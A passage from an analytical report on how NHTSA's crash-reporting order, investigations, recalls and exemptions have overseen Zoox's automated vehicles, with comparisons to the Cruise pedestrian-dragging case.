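Counting every tow as a sign of severity made backing crashes look ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the severe group. Similarly, Zoox's crash near Las Vegas in June 2025 was minor but ended in a tow.

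Empty vehicles complicate any comparison of injuries. About 52% of the driverless crashes involved a vehicle with nobody inside. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied automated vehicles, the share rose to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. This is another reason to separate Zoox's robotaxis, which can drive empty between rides, from its test vehicles, which have at least an operator on board.

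The companies' narratives may also be an unreliable guide to which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the point-of-contact fields showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The language model, which saw only the narratives, classified 7 of those crashes the same way. Jang had instructed it to ignore fault and consider only the contact between the vehicles, but the companies' wording seems to have influenced it anyway. Jang therefore used the structured fields for the rear-end ratio.

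Narratives also leave things out. Of 512 crashes in which the form named a police agency, the model classified 240 as too minor to report to the police, and in 237 of these the narrative didn't mention the police. Jang gives no separate figures for Zoox, so Zoox's narratives may be better or worse than average. It makes sense to check each narrative against the fields for contact area, air bags, injury and police involvement.

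## Judging the order as a check on Zoox: investigations, recalls and gaps

NHTSA can check a company's crash narrative against other evidence. If reports under the order suggest a defect, the agency can open an investigation and demand the company's video, data logs and mileage, as it did with Zoox in 2024.

### The hard-braking investigation

On April 24, 2024, a Highlander was driving itself through Las Vegas when it braked hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, the software in another Highlander wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and a motorcyclist riding between lanes hit it from behind. Zoox reported each crash the next day and offered to discuss it with NHTSA. It also took temporary measures, which it did not describe, to contain the problem.

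On May 10, 16 days after the first crash, NHTSA opened PE24015, a preliminary evaluation, which is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), lists the prompt as "SGO Review", meaning the agency's own review of reports under the order. Both motorcyclists had minor injuries.

The Associated Press covered the case three days later in *Amazon self-driving robotaxi unit Zoox under U.S. investigation* (2024), published by Fortune. The article got the main facts right and noted that Zoox had reported the crashes under the order. But it described only the robotaxi and didn't mention that both crashes involved Highlanders, so many readers must have pictured driverless robotaxis.

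NHTSA then asked Zoox for far more than a crash report contains. In both crashes, the Highlander had braked for somebody who was not ahead of it. In *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), NHTSA asked for every collision since January 2023 that fit this pattern, with video and data logs starting 30 seconds before each one. It also asked for monthly counts, going back to June 2021, of how often the system had braked harder than 0.4g, a loss of about 9 mph every second. And it asked for the miles driven with the system engaged, by month and area, with and without a human supervisor on board. Zoox risked daily civil penalties for an incomplete answer, and it replied by the July 12 deadline.

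From these data, NHTSA concluded that Zoox's system had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users. According to NHTSA's closing notice, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), Zoox had reported the three that caused injuries. The fourth was not reportable under the order, though NHTSA did not explain why. The agency seems to have learned of that collision from Zoox's reply.

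The third reported crash, 30610-4810, was missing from the opening notice. Its ID is five below that of a report NHTSA should have published in March 2023, so NHTSA had probably held the report for more than a year before the two motorcycle crashes made it look like part of a pattern. A single report of a rear-end collision is easy to overlook, especially if the company's narrative focuses on the other person's behavior.

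Zoox released new software to its test vehicles on July 30, 2024, and to its robotaxis on November 7. In meetings with NHTSA, it said that neither problem had recurred since April 28 and that neither had ever occurred on a robotaxi. It also argued that neither was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes mild. NHTSA evidently disagreed, and on March 13, 2025, Zoox filed recall 25E019, covering 258 vehicles, "in light of NHTSA's position". NHTSA closed the case on March 31, citing the recall and data showing that the hard braking had been resolved.

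The case is good evidence that the order can lead investigators to a defect, but weaker evidence that the order got the defect fixed, because Zoox had begun to contain both problems before the investigation opened and might have rewritten the software anyway. The recall did not change how the vehicles drove, since every affected vehicle had already been running the new software for four months. NHTSA clearly did learn of a fourth collision and obtain a public acknowledgment, which Zoox had resisted making.

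### Two recalls that followed a single crash

Between March 2025 and July 2026, Zoox filed five recalls of its driving software. Three followed crashes that it had reported under the order.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | What started it | Reported under the order | All affected vehicles updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E019, March 2025 | 258 | Unnecessary hard braking | Crashes on April 24 and 28, 2024 | Next day | November 7, 2024 |
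| 25E029, May 2025 | 270 | Wrong prediction about a car entering from a driveway | Crash on April 8, 2025 | Five days later | April 17, 2025 |
| 25E037, May 2025 | 270 | Losing track of a person lying beside the vehicle | Crash on May 8, 2025 | Next day | May 21, 2025 |
| 25E090, December 2025 | 332 | Crossing lane lines near intersections | Lane crossing on August 26, 2025 | No crash to report | December 19, 2025 |
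| 26E044, July 2026 | 105 | Failing to detect heavy smoke | Fire scene on June 20, 2026 | No crash described | July 15, 2026 |

The April 2025 crash involved an empty robotaxi and a passenger car in Las Vegas, and nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) traces the crash to a faulty prediction. At speeds above 40 mph, if a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could overestimate the chance that the car would keep coming. The robotaxi would plan its path around that prediction and have no time to correct it. Zoox suspended all driverless driving after the crash, resumed it two days later on roads with lower speed limits, and had new software on every vehicle by April 17.

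In the San Francisco crash of May 8, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that a vehicle traveling below 0.5 meters per second, about 1 mph, could lose track of a person lying beside it. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the company again suspended driverless driving, reported the crash the next day and had a software fix within a week. It deployed the fix on May 21, after further checks and several meetings with NHTSA, and filed the recall a day later.

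In this case the recall took two weeks, compared with almost 11 months for hard braking. Zoox did not dispute the defect, and NHTSA apparently didn't need a formal investigation. The order made sure that NHTSA heard about the crash, but the response was fast because of Zoox. The suspension was also Zoox's decision. The order doesn't let NHTSA halt a service, and it doesn't require a company to get approval before starting one.

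Zoox might not have to report the same crash under the order today, because the rider struck the robotaxi. If no other trigger applied, Zoox would include the crash in a monthly report, or not report it if the damage was slight. The two motorcycle crashes of April 2024 might also have gone into monthly reports under the current rules. Those reports would have been due on May 15, five days after NHTSA opened its investigation.

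### Two recalls that began without a crash

On August 26, 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic, but nobody hit it. By December 5, Zoox had found 62 cases in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes them to several causes, including mislabeled double-parked vehicles, sudden changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. None of the 62 led to a collision, so none was reportable under the order, and Zoox's crash reports alone would have shown no sign of the problem.

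Zoox mentions "ongoing conversations" with NHTSA about the lane crossings but doesn't say how those conversations began. They probably began because of an exemption that Zoox had received three weeks before the first crossing. The exemption resulted from a separate investigation into whether the robotaxi met federal vehicle standards, as Zoox had certified. NHTSA inspected two vehicles and found multiple apparent violations, and Zoox then applied for permission to run a demonstration program with vehicles that don't comply.

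NHTSA's (2025) approval letter imposed reporting duties that go well beyond the order. Zoox had to notify the agency whenever a robotaxi put someone's safety at risk, whether or not there was a crash. It had one business day to report crashes, other risky contact and injuries, and five business days to report other events, including "unexpected lane departures". If Zoox complied, NHTSA knew about the wide turn by early September.

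The smoke recall is a clearer case, because the order played no part in it. On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the scene in Las Vegas. Firefighters had not yet put out cones. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes no collision or injury, and states that Zoox told NHTSA about the event on June 25 under the exemption program.

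NHTSA had already banned the robotaxis from driving in heavy smoke, as a condition of their exemption. The exemption letter allowed for vehicles meeting such conditions unexpectedly, so Zoox did not necessarily break the rule. But the ban depends on software that can recognize smoke, and Zoox conceded in its recall that its software sometimes could not.

Zoox filed the first version of that recall on July 8, a week before it released the new software. It was under some pressure by then. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, had written to robotaxi companies about vehicles that drove into emergency scenes or blocked first responders.

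The two recalls show the order's largest gap. A robotaxi that stops in the path of oncoming traffic is dangerous even if no car is coming, but the order covers it only if there is a crash. The exemption fills much of this gap for robotaxis, but it does not cover the Highlanders, which run the same kind of software and were also part of the lane-crossing recall. If a Highlander drifts into the opposing lane and there is no crash, neither the order nor the exemption requires Zoox to report it. Zoox then has only the general duty of every manufacturer to notify NHTSA once it has determined that a safety defect exists.

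### When a company leaves something out

Even when there is a crash, NHTSA first learns of it from the company's account. A crash involving Cruise showed how much this matters. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran into her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial reports under the order.

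NHTSA and Cruise settled the matter in a consent order in September 2024. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, draw up a plan to improve its reporting and give NHTSA extra information about its operations for at least two years. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors deferred the case on condition that Cruise met the agreement's terms.

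The case shows that a company can break the law by leaving facts out of a report, even if everything in the report is accurate. Cruise had disclosed the crash but omitted the worst part, which was what the vehicle did after the first impact. The defect in Zoox's scooter crash also involved the vehicle's behavior after the first impact.

It is less certain that the penalties are large enough to deter a company. They totaled $2 million, a small sum for Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, although the criminal admission presumably worried executives more than the fine did. California's response was more damaging. About three weeks after the crash, the state used its licensing power to suspend Cruise's driverless permits, a power the order does not give NHTSA.

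There was also video of the dragging, so investigators could prove what Cruise had left out. An omission about the software's reasons for braking would be harder to catch, because the evidence is in the company's own logs. NHTSA compares reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. These can help in a disputed case such as one on the AI Incident Database's *Zoox* page, in which a robotaxi hit the open door of a parked car in San Francisco in January 2026 and allegedly injured a man's hand. Zoox reportedly said the door had opened suddenly. The police opened an investigation and California's motor vehicle department reviewed the crash, so NHTSA has other sources to check. It usually won't have them for a minor collision with no injury and no police involvement.

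### The 2026 renewal

NHTSA had a chance to close some of these gaps in 2026. A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect this kind of information, and the order's three-year approval dated from March 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) proposed renewing it for another three years under the rules as amended in 2025.

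NHTSA received fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported renewing the order but asked for changes. NHTSA responded in May in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) and decided to keep the order unchanged.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to file the urgent reports. NHTSA refused, noting that companies can file early to avoid a weekend and add information later. The Alliance also questioned NHTSA's estimates of the work involved. NHTSA lists Consumer Reports among those who objected to the definitions of "crash" or "notice", and among those concerned about what the public files withhold and whether they are accurate and complete. The agency kept both definitions. It promised to keep reviewing the material that companies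 mark as confidential, but said it could not legally share that material even with state governments. States can suspend a robotaxi service, as California did with Cruise, but they may have to decide without the full federal report.

NHTSA mainly defended the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects. Investigators can ask for mileage or more detail if they need it, and requiring reports to be verified first would delay the warning. Requiring companies to report near misses would add to their workload. The agency also pointed out that the order is only one of its sources and that companies must report defects regardless of it.

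The hard-braking case supports most of this argument. Two short reports were enough to start an investigation, and NHTSA then obtained the mileage and braking data that the order doesn't collect. But the investigation depended on those reports. Follow-up powers are of little use against a problem that no report mentions, and no report under the order covered Zoox's 62 lane crossings.

NHTSA's defense of the damage threshold is less convincing. NHTSA wrote that "fender bender" reports seldom help its investigators, and that companies must still report the more severe crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one, "such as when there is an injury". Under the order, though, an injury triggers a report only if somebody goes to a hospital. The scooter rider's minor injuries might not have met this condition, yet that crash exposed a defect in 270 vehicles.

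NHTSA's approval to collect the reports also apparently lapsed during the renewal. In March, the agency asked for an "extension" of a "currently approved" collection, but by May it was asking for a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one. By law, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number, so a lapse could in principle have made it harder for NHTSA to act against a company that stopped filing. Zoox, at least, continued to file reports on crashes in June and July. It is unclear whether the budget office has since granted the request. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask that near misses and mileage be reported.

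### What the July 2026 approval adds

Zoox's commercial exemption adds reporting duties separate from those in the order. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox must tell NHTSA about crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and must publish maps of where the robotaxis operate. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, and NHTSA can revise its operating conditions during that time through Operational Authorizations (NHTSA, 2026).

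According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, Zoox must file monthly reports on events such as disengagements of the driving system, lane departures and traffic citations. After an incident, it must supply crash data, video and any police report within a set time. It must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.

Much of this continues the 2025 demonstration program, which required a different kind of data from crash reports. Every month, Zoox had to list each robotaxi's mileage, each time a remote worker gave unplanned help, and each time a vehicle sped up or slowed down by more than 0.5g or 95% of its maximum braking, whichever was lower. In 2024, NHTSA had needed a formal investigation to get similar braking and mileage figures. With the monthly reports, it could watch for a rise in hard braking before anyone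 rear-ended a robotaxi.

The exemptions also give NHTSA control over the service, which the order does not. Under the 2025 program, Zoox could run no more than 50 robotaxis at a time until it had submitted a month of data and met with the agency. Under the 2026 terms, NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission, and Zoox must be able to stop every vehicle if the agency identifies an imminent danger. Morrison told Reuters that NHTSA would be able to "pull the exemption" over major safety problems.

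NHTSA holds these powers because the robotaxi needs an exemption for lacking equipment that the vehicle standards require, not because a computer drives it. A company that puts its driving system into an ordinary car, as Zoox did with its Highlanders, needs no such exemption. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards, and said in its July announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes. Without the exemptions, NHTSA would lose the extra reports and the power to stop the fleet unless new rules replaced them.

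The exemption reports are also much harder for the public to use than the crash reports. The 2025 letter requires Zoox to email its incident notices and monthly figures to the agency, but makes no provision for publishing them. Outsiders could read about the lane crossings and the smoke because Zoox filed recalls. If NHTSA and Zoox agree that a pattern of near misses is not a defect, there may be no public record of it.
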